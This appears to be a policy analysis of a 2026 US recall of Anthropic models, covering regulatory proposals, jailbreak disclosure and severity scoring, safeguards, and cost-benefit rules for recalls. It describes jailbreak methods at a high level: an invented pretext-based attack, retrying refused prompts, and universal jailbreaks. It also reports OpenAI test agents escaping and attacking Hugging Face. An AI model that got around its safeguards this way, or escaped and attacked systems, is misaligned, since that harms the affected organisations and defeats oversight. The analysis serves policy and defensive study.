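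A more basic weakness is that a careful new law might add to officials' existing powers without limiting them. The Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act but leave the Commerce Department's export controls unchanged. An official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still send a private letter like Lutnick's. The Atlantic Council's plan is better here because it would tie the Bureau of Industry and Security to a finding by CAISI, but it concedes that no statute can stop a future administration from acting differently. A statute could only give courts a clearer standard to enforce.

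### What Anthropic asked for

Two days before the government recalled two of Anthropic's models, the company called for a power to recall models. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Amodei compared leading AI models to aircraft. He argued that they should have to pass tests and audits, and that the government should ensure a release is "blocked or reversed" if the model falls short of high safety standards. He wanted the power to cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

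Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), the proposal that accompanied the essay, suggests that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. A government agency could step in if a company skipped these duties, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, "in extreme cases", limits on models already in use.

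Anthropic lists several ways to restrain the agency, which lawmakers could combine. They could require the agency to ask a court for any remedy, with temporary measures allowed when a catastrophe is imminent. They could also require it to treat all models with equivalent abilities alike. Under the option called "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the violations listed above, not on its own assessment of a risk.

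This last option would greatly weaken a recall power. Suppose an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak in a model a month after its evaluator has approved it. Even if the agency agreed that the danger was severe, it could not act until the evaluator or the company changed its assessment. The developer would normally choose and hire the evaluator. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop around for a lenient one, and suggests licensing evaluators, rating them and perhaps assigning them at random. Random assignment would make the option less worrying, but the agency would still depend on the evaluator or the company to reopen a case.

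Anthropic kept its position after the recall, repeating in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order against Fable 5 did not meet this standard. Without the earlier essay, the demand for fair procedure would look like something the company had thought of under pressure.

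Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Thierer agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but still called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. The company's warnings probably made officials more willing to act. But Anthropic had asked for a power with tests, published results and judicial review, and officials instead sent it a letter that gave a vague reason.

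### What OpenAI asked for

On 3 June, a week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a federal framework that builds on state laws, with CAISI as the government's main institution for the safety of advanced AI. In July, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), promoted "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Under this approach, states adopt similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard.

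OpenAI's position became firmer after the Hugging Face incident. In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's 2025 law on safety disclosures by AI developers. One rule would require a developer to promptly notify an organisation if a model under development or evaluation had broken through the organisation's security and reached its protected systems or data. OpenAI had just been through such a case. Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe was only part of OpenAI's aim.

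On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. OpenAI wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that this was close to the approach of the EU, which had just agreed to cut back its own rules.

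In the post, OpenAI also endorses four California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent assessors, AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would require makers of synthetic genes to screen for dangerous material. Lehane admits that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them and says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in what models can do. He also lists support for state laws in New York and Illinois.

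In its September post, OpenAI neither asks for nor opposes a government power to recall deployed models. Lehane writes that the company will slow or stop systems it cannot make safe, and that governments should agree on "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. He doesn't say who could force a company that misses such a bar to withdraw its model. OpenAI also promises to support federal bills that "materially" raise the safety bar, and such a bill could contain a recall power.

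Companies that lobby Congress have to report their total spending every quarter and list the bills and topics they discussed, but they don't have to divide the spending between bills or state which side they were on. A filing that listed the AI Kill Switch Act would show that the company had discussed the bill, but not whether it wanted the bill to pass. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing models and on job losses, without giving an amount. The companies' own texts are better evidence of their positions than these filings, though they show only what each company is willing to say in public.

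### Predictable rules or rules they can shape

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by getting rules that keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected Amodei's June essay to bring new accusations of this kind.

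Amodei had replied to Sacks within about a week. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers.

Anthropic's June proposal supports this reply. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Start-ups would be exempt until they became very large. The proposal also includes terms that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue, and developers that followed the federal rules could still be liable under state law. Anthropic opposes preemption of state law unless Congress passes a law at least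 as strong as the company's own framework.

But rules can also favour one large company over another. Anthropic already publishes detailed reports on its models' risks and lets outsiders test them, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does neither. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in such a law, whatever its motives. That isn't an argument against the law. It is good for careless rivals to have to pay for reports and tests if these make models safer.

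OpenAI openly wants to influence the details. Lehane writes that the company is developing its own framework for reporting cases in which a model acts against its developer's wishes, and hopes that this "can help inform" federal requirements. The company that writes the first working procedure often decides which incidents count as serious and which stay internal. Lehane answers the broader suspicion by arguing that leading laboratories largely set their own rules today, and that democratically accountable standards would leave them with less power. He is right if Congress takes over setting the rules, but if officials merely copy a company's framework, little changes except the framework's legal status.

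A developer that can lose its best product within hours on undisclosed evidence has good reason to want published criteria and a judge. But the wish for predictable rules doesn't explain why Anthropic would let lawmakers forbid an agency to use its own judgement. Both companies probably want control as well as predictability. In a recall, the two motives lead to different views on who should decide that a model is dangerous. A company that mainly wants predictability could accept an agency that does its own tests, gives its reasons and sometimes rules against the company, while one that wants control would try to keep influence over the evaluators, the definitions or the power to shut the model off.

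We would learn more from the companies' positions on a particular bill than from their general principles. Lehane's post doesn't name a federal bill, and Anthropic published its framework six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill.

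## Safeguards that AI companies can build against a recall

The United States has no published list of what would get an AI model recalled, and Congress may take years to write one. Until then, developers can try to make a recall less likely, keep part of their service running if one happens, or help customers manage without the model. Some of these safeguards also make the model less dangerous, while others protect only the company's revenue.

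In the table, "documented" means at least one company already uses the safeguard, and "possible" means it is still a proposal or advice.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wider safety margin | Chance of a recall | Documented: Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one |
| Rewards for reported jailbreaks | Chance of a recall | Documented for weapons-related jailbreaks; Anthropic's programme for hacking-related ones is unpaid |
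| Round-the-clock monitoring of reports | Chance of a recall | Announced by Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Shared severity scale | Chance of a recall | Published in draft |
| Identity or nationality checks | Size of the outage | Possible; Anthropic had no reliable nationality check in June |
| Separate public and restricted versions | Size of the outage | Documented: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Automatic fallback to an older model | Size of the outage | Documented for single blocked requests; possible for a whole recall |
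| Several suppliers | Harm to customers | Documented: GitHub's Copilot offers models from several developers |
| Contract terms | Harm to customers | Possible |
| Models hosted outside the United States | Harm to customers | Possible, though the protection depends on who controls the model |

### Making a recall less likely

In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its safeguards against hacking. In early July it published a detailed list of what the resulting classifiers should block. They should always block work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. They should also block penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Anthropic wants to allow low-risk security work,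 such as looking for flaws that other models can also find, but the classifiers still block a large fraction of it.

Most of these unwanted blocks fall within the safety margin. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a case in which its writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and a classifier passed the request to Opus 4.8.

A wide margin keeps attackers further from the dangerous abilities but also gives outsiders more rules to break. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only work inside the margin. If Anthropic had allowed that work, the same answers would not have counted as a jailbreak, and Amazon would have had little to report. A wide margin therefore protects a developer from a recall only if officials can distinguish a bypass that stays inside the margin from one that reaches the dangerous abilities.

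Officials may also recall a model with strong safeguards and leave models with weaker safeguards alone. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques, running 1,500 attacks against each model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one on either would cost more than $14,200. Yet Fable 5 is the only one of the four that the US government is known to have forced offline.

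FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had fixed the flaw that Amazon reported, so the original version might have done slightly worse. The test also covers only known techniques. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI, which Gleave heads, had found none. Still, the comparison suggests that officials care more about what a model can do, or about how its developer treats them, than about how well its safeguards work. If so, a better classifier may lower the chance of a recall less than the developer hopes.

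A developer has more time to fix a jailbreak if it learns of the problem before officials do. Most developers make jailbreaks difficult to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so. Google's users can press a thumbs-down button under an answer, but they can't describe the method, and they get no confirmation that the report has arrived. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained step by step how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

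OpenAI and Anthropic both run reward programmes for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, they can't reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after the jailbreaks have been fixed. Its new programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but is far more open. Anyone can take part without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

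Rewarding researchers on the condition that they keep jailbreaks secret can lower the chance of a recall without making anyone safer, because officials can't act on a jailbreak they never hear about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want non-disclosure agreements to let researchers tell governments about the jailbreaks they find.

Rewards for reporting jailbreaks would probably not have prevented the June recall, since Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly and without payment. But Anthropic had at most about two days before the White House heard about it too. The team that Anthropic is setting up to watch for reports day and night might help by testing the technique on other models and sending officials the results before they decide what to do. It would be unlikely to finish a fix in that time, because the classifier added in June took until the end of the month. For the most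 severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Resilient Cyber describes a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Because developers cannot prevent every jailbreak, they and officials need a way to agree on which ones matter, and in June they had none. The Ukrainian computer magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, citing Politico, reports in *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ* that the White House and Anthropic began working on common criteria during the recall, partly to settle when the government should step in.

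Anthropic's proposal, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, scores hacking-related jailbreaks on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available, including other AI models. A jailbreak scores higher if it speeds up experts than if it helps only novices.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets and kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
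- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little work and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) rating between CJS-0 (informational) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum rating, which graders may raise, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed an unknown flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour for many hacking tasks gets CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack found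 in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in June were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, later published a similar scale. The scale gives each criterion 0 to 3 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is taking comments on this first version until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

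As an invented case, suppose that a model will write attack code for web servers if the user pretends to be preparing a training course. This takes about 20 carefully worded messages. The code is better than any other available model can write, but not as good as the same model would produce without safeguards. A researcher with an ordinary account has discovered the trick and told only the developer. On the Forum's scale, a reasonable grading might be:

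| Criterion | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Score in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 2: better than other available models, but short of the unprotected one |
| Breadth | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign | 1: many web servers, but one kind of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can do it with little effort | 1: 20 messages from a skilled user |
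| Discoverability | Needs a very expensive search or special access | Anyone can look it up | 1: found with an ordinary account, but not published |

The total is 5 out of 12. A week later, somebody posts a program online that sends all 20 messages automatically. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability both rise to 3, which brings the total to 9, although the model has not changed. A few months after that, a competitor releases a model that will write the same attack code for anyone who asks. The capability gain drops to 0, so under Anthropic's rule the jailbreak is now classed as informational.

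Anthropic explains this moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers a great advantage, but a model that finds it today gives them none, because every security scanner detects it. A moving baseline makes sense when an authority is deciding whether to withdraw one model, since attackers could keep using the others. But it also means a developer's rating can improve merely because somebody else has released a more dangerous product.

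If Anthropic's own tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit. Anthropic was therefore proposing a scale that gives a very low score to the jailbreak that led to its recall. Capability gain is still a good criterion, but somebody other than the developer should run the comparison with other models.

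Resilient Cyber has a different objection, that a jailbreak score has the same weakness as CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for ordinary software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped making federal agencies set their repair priorities by CVSS because it ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and how important the affected system is. Similarly, the same jailbreak may be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a disaster in a model that can change a company's live systems on its own. Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to own the scale, ideally OWASP, a software security organisation. Its writer is a founding member of OWASP's own project for scoring AI flaws, but the worry about developers grading themselves is still reasonable.

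A low score also protects a developer only if officials accept it. As long as the White House keeps its review framework secret, outsiders can't tell whether a CJS-1 rating would influence a review.

### Shortening the outage

Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in June if it had been able to check nationality. Checking is fairly simple for individual subscribers. The developer asks for a passport or proof of permanent residence, marks the account as verified, and blocks unverified accounts while the order is in force.

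Business customers are harder to check. When a company's software sends a request to a model, the developer can see which company is paying but usually not which employee asked. Each customer would have to check its own staff, and cloud companies and businesses that have built the model into a product would have to run checks too. Forrester warns that getting them all to comply would be far harder than announcing the rule. The law firm Steptoe expects that international firms might end up using citizenship instead of role to decide who may use which AI tool. Those firms' lawyers, personnel departments and security teams would then have to agree on what data to collect and who may see it.

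A nationality check also protects a company only from an order based on nationality. Anthropic says officials had first demanded that it withdraw both models for everyone. The check does little to make the model safer, because it doesn't stop an American attacker or a foreign attacker using someone else's account.

Checking users' professions and past conduct could do more for safety. Anthropic says it will keep blocking penetration testing and similar work until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". With a reliable check, it could give a security company the full model and everyone else a restricted one. It already does this for organisations, using Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

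The recall still spread from Fable 5 to Mythos 5, even though they are separate versions of the same underlying model. To keep one version online during a recall of the other, a developer may have to train them separately, so that the public version lacks the most dangerous abilities even when its safeguards fail. This would cost much more than adding a classifier and might make the public version worse at ordinary programming.

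An automatic fallback to another model can keep customers' products working. Anthropic uses one for individual blocked requests, but during the June shutdown Willison got only an error message. Anthropic could have redirected all requests itself, though not every customer would have wanted this. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their data rules, validation procedures and promises to their own customers before switching models.

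The older model also has to fall outside the recall order. Opus 4.8 had matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, so officials who judged models by those results alone would have had to recall both.

### What customers can do

Forrester advises companies that depend on an AI model to prepare for its recall by putting a layer of software between their own programs and the models they use, so that they can redirect requests without rewriting each program. It also advises them to test a substitute in advance and list every process that depends on one particular model.

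Some of this dependence is hard to spot. Greenberg Traurig warns that some tools automatically switch to the newest model, and that aliases (names that stand for a model in a program) may point to a different model than expected. It also advises companies to record when they stopped using a recalled model and what they used instead.

A second supplier helps most if the same event is unlikely to affect both suppliers. Suppose a bank uses two models, each with a 5% chance of being recalled in a given year. If the recalls are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But if officials apply the same standard to every model with the same flaw, as fairness to developers requires, the chance could be close to 5%. An older, less capable model may then be a better backup than a competitor's newest one.

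A bank may also buy two products without realising that both run on the same model. Forrester recommends asking suppliers which AI models are in their products, how they will announce changes, and whether they have tested substitutes. A clause that guarantees notice may not help in a recall, because the law may forbid the developer from warning anyone. A contract can still provide for refunds, let the customer end it early, or require the supplier to keep a substitute ready.

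Hosting a model outside the United States does not help much if an American company controls it, since an order like the one in June applies everywhere. A European or Chinese developer's own model would be harder for the US government to reach. But Forrester calls the instinct to move to a foreign supplier "understandable and wrong", because other governments have export controls too, and American companies have more reason to fear government access if they use a Chinese model. It recommends keeping foreign models as backups, along with models that companies run on their own machines, where no developer can switch them off.

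### Why a firm may choose the less safe option

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between these safeguards. In an invented example, a developer estimates a 10% chance of a recall in the next year, which would cost it $300 million. A better classifier costs $12 million, makes serious jailbreaks rarer, and cuts the chance of a recall to 4%. An identity check costs $10 million and leaves the chance at 10%, but it keeps verified Americans online during a recall, which cuts the loss to $120 million.

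| Choice | Cost of safeguards | Expected loss from a recall | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% of $300m = $30m | $30m |
| Classifier | $12m | 4% of $300m = $12m | $24m |
| Identity check | $10m | 10% of $120m = $12m | $22m |
| Both | $22m | 4% of $120m = $4.8m | $26.8m |

The firm buys only the identity check, because it is cheaper than the classifier and either one would cut the firm's expected loss from $30 million to $12 million. Only the classifier would make the model harder to misuse, but the firm doesn't count the harm an attacker might do to other people.

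Once the firm has the identity check, it also has less reason to add the classifier, just as someone with good theft insurance has less reason to buy a better lock. By itself, the classifier would save $18 million in expected losses, more than its price. But the check makes a recall less expensive, so adding the classifier now saves only $7.2 million.

Suppose misuse of the model costs other people an average of $40 million a year and the classifier would halve that cost. The firm then saves $2 million for itself by forgoing a $20 million benefit to others.

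Because the two totals are so close, small changes in the assumptions can reverse the choice:

- **Price.** The firm prefers the classifier if it costs less than $10 million. It also does so if more than $2 million worth of customers leave because they don't want to show a passport. False alarms push the other way, since a classifier that annoys programmers costs more than its development budget.
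- **Effect on the chance of a recall.** If the classifier cuts the chance to 3%, its total falls to $21 million and it wins. If it cuts the chance only to 6%, the total is $30 million, and the firm might as well do nothing.
- **Who loses access.** The example assumes that every recall spares verified Americans. If more than one recall in nine covers all users, the identity check becomes the worse purchase.
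- **Size of the risk.** A higher chance of a recall does not change which safeguard is better as long as each still removes 60% of the expected loss. But above a chance of about 17%, or above a loss of $500 million, the firm does best to buy both.

The assumption about who loses access is the least certain, given what officials reportedly asked for first in June. The classifier's effect is also uncertain, because the government recalled Fable 5 despite its strong safeguards.

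Real developers have other reasons to build classifiers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, all its members have published safety frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and such frameworks call for more safeguards once a model reaches certain abilities. Anthropic built most of Fable 5's safeguards before any government had recalled one of its models. The example shows only the direction in which the fear of a recall pushes a company, and that push matters most for companies that otherwise care little about safety.

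### Rules that would reward the safer choice

The government could give good safeguards more weight in its recall decisions. It could publish its criteria and commit not to recall a model that has passed independent tests unless somebody finds a jailbreak above a stated severity. If this lowered the chance of a recall with the classifier from 4% to just under 3.3%, the firm in the example would buy the classifier. Secret criteria discourage spending on safeguards, because a firm can't count on getting credit for it. Officials would still need to be able to act on a severe jailbreak that the tests had missed.

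They could also require every leading developer to meet a minimum standard. FAR.AI has published one that lists attacks a model should withstand, all using publicly documented techniques that some developers already defend against. If the standard required the classifier, the firm in the example would pay only $2 million more, and careless competitors would have to pay as well. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest leading models that attackers can reach, since an attacker refused by one model can try another. A voluntary standard from the Frontier Model Forum would not be enough, because xAI, whose model was the cheapest to break, was not a member in June. However, a minimum standard does little to improve the strongest models, which already pass.

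Another option is to make developers pay for some of the harm. In the example, liability for more than a tenth of the damage from misuse would make the classifier the cheaper choice. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that fear of lawsuits can lead a developer to ignore reports of jailbreaks, because a written record might later help prove negligence. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving some protection to companies that record reports and fix the flaws quickly.

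All these rules need someone other than the developer to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers first publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrules the expert, its leadership should have to sign off, and the case should appear in published statistics. Later, an independent clearing house would accept reports all year, grade them by one set of rules, and pay researchers with money from the developers. It would tell the government and all affected developers about a flaw at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix it before the researcher published it.

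Ordinary software has had a body of this kind, the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre, though it depends on developers choosing to respond. If such a system had covered Amazon's jailbreak, OpenAI and Moonshot would have received the report along with Anthropic and the government, and a grader with no competing product would have checked whether their models could do the same thing.

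## Whether the power to recall will last

Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. As long as the most capable models run on servers that a few companies control, a government that orders one offline can expect it to happen just as quickly. Companies are also likely to comply. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake and had a fairly good legal case against it, but it obeyed the same evening. Any developer with staff and customers in the United States would face the same pressure.

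This is a good argument about hosted models that are already on sale, but some dangerous models are open-weight and others are still being tested. Even when officials can recall a model, doing so may not be worthwhile if attackers can use another model or too many people depend on the recalled one.

### How far open-weight models trail

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, the recall power weakens as such models catch up with the best hosted ones.

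In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also gave the models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 in that attack, and Opus 4.5 was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

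The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-protected targets. But the US government's testers at CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. They likened its overall ability to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published another estimate in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The newest figure, from late November, is a projection in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

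| Source | Date | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | General | Up to 9 months (projection) |

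In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index of general ability by the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In Mozilla's September report the best open model was only three points behind the leader, but Artificial Analysis has changed its index since then, which explains part of the difference. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a clear trend. The gap may be growing, because the US has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers have made it harder to train a rival model on their models' answers.

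The gap between hosted and open-weight models limits how long a recall can be useful. Suppose open-weight models take six months to match a new hosted model. Recalling the hosted model on its first day keeps its abilities from attackers for at most six months, and recalling it after five months does so for at most one. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best hosted models to fix their systems before everyone has similar tools. The June recall took 14 days of this time from the American organisations working with Mythos 5, and more from those abroad.

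An open-weight model also doesn't have to be the best to be dangerous. In October Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Mozilla had published security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to identify the flaws they corrected and wrote working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Downloading a model is much easier than running it, though. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 specialised chips. Most attackers would have to rent these from a cloud company, which could refuse. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on its chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading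 models from a year or less before.

The White House's voluntary review could catch a dangerous open-weight model before its release, but so far it reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The leading open models also come from Chinese companies, which would have little reason to take part.

### Models under test

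The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

A recall would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no customer was involved. At least one of the models was unreleased. The company had to contain the agents and change how it trained and tested its models. In August it announced that it had voluntarily paused part of its training for two weeks, and it chose to keep its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month.

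Officials might have been able to use export controls to interfere with a dangerous test. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, and the policy writer Dean Ball remarked that this might accidentally be the first regulation of AI systems that help to build better ones. But barring foreign employees is a very indirect way to stop a test, since American employees could carry on with it.

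Developers also use their best models internally for research before selling them, so a model may cause its first serious accident while it has no customers. An authority would then need to know what is happening inside the company and have the power to stop training and testing, and a recall power does not provide either.

### When attackers have alternatives

A recall prevents little harm if attackers can do the same damage with another model. Anthropic's tests suggested that this was true of the June jailbreak. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

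Users can easily switch to another model. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes a team that relied almost entirely on Fable 5 for programming and moved to OpenAI's Codex within hours of the shutdown. An attacker could presumably have done the same, unless the replacement had better safeguards.

Officials could respond by recalling every hosted model with the same dangerous ability. This would be fairer to the first company and give attackers fewer options, but customers would also have fewer models to use, and the open-weight models would remain. After the June order, Zvi Mowshowitz asked in his newsletter, thezvi, which company would be next, given that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

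### When users depend on the model

The June recall was a mild test of whether a government can withstand the consequences of switching off a model. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted little immediate economic damage in Europe, because the models were only days old and probably no company had built its whole business on them. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that a recall becomes harder once people have used a model for more than a year.

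Dependence on AI will probably grow quickly. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites a survey in which 83% of chief executives worldwide reported pressure to introduce AI and data systems faster. Once a model earns billions, its developer, investors and cloud partners also have a reason to fight a recall order that they might have accepted in its first week.

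The use of AI in security makes the decision to recall a model harder, because a recall can create some of the danger it is meant to prevent. According to the German Marshall Fund, the average time to fix a software flaw fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI scanning became common, and a recall could slow these repairs again. In early June, days before the American order, the EU had arranged for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Mythos 5.

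### A simple rule for recalls

An authority could weigh these considerations with a simple rule. It should recall a model if

p × H × (1 − s) > C

Here *p* is the probability that the suspected danger is real, and *H* is the harm the model would cause each day if it is. *s* is the share of that harm that would happen anyway because attackers would use other models. *C* is the daily damage from the recall itself, including lost work, lost revenue and weaker defences. The left side is the expected harm that one day of recall would prevent.

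The numbers in these three cases are invented:

| Case | p | H | s | C | Expected harm prevented per day | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, no substitutes | 0.2 | $500m | 0 | $40m | $100m | Recall |
| Good substitutes for attackers | 0.2 | $500m | 0.7 | $40m | $30m | Leave online |
| More dependent customers | 0.2 | $500m | 0 | $120m | $100m | Leave online |

In the first case, a recall is worthwhile if the danger is more than 8% likely to be real. That threshold rises to about 27% in the second case and 24% in the third. Officials can still recall a model that has substitutes or many dependent customers, but they need better evidence, which usually takes longer to gather.

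Officials can also use the rule to decide when to end a recall, by applying it again every day. Suppose they take the model offline in the first case, and tests over the weekend lower the probability of danger from 20% to 5%. The recall now prevents an expected $25 million of harm a day but costs $40 million, so they should end it.

Substitutes also help customers, which lowers *C*. If customers in the second case could avoid 70% of their losses by switching to another model, the recall would cost only $12 million a day and would be worthwhile again. Substitutes are therefore a reason against a recall only if they serve attackers better than they serve customers. Open-weight models with weak safeguards may do that. When AISI tested such models, safeguards hardly got in its way, and when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI got past the refusal by asking again a few times. A hosted model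 with strong safeguards has the opposite effect, because most customers can move to it but most attackers cannot.

Both *s* and *C* tend to rise after a release. Suppose that in the first case a recall costs only $5 million a day at launch, but the cost doubles every two months as more customers rely on the model. Meanwhile, open-weight models catch up, so *s* rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 over six months.

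| Months after release | s | Expected harm prevented per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100m | $5m |
| 2 | 0.3 | $70m | $10m |
| 4 | 0.6 | $40m | $20m |
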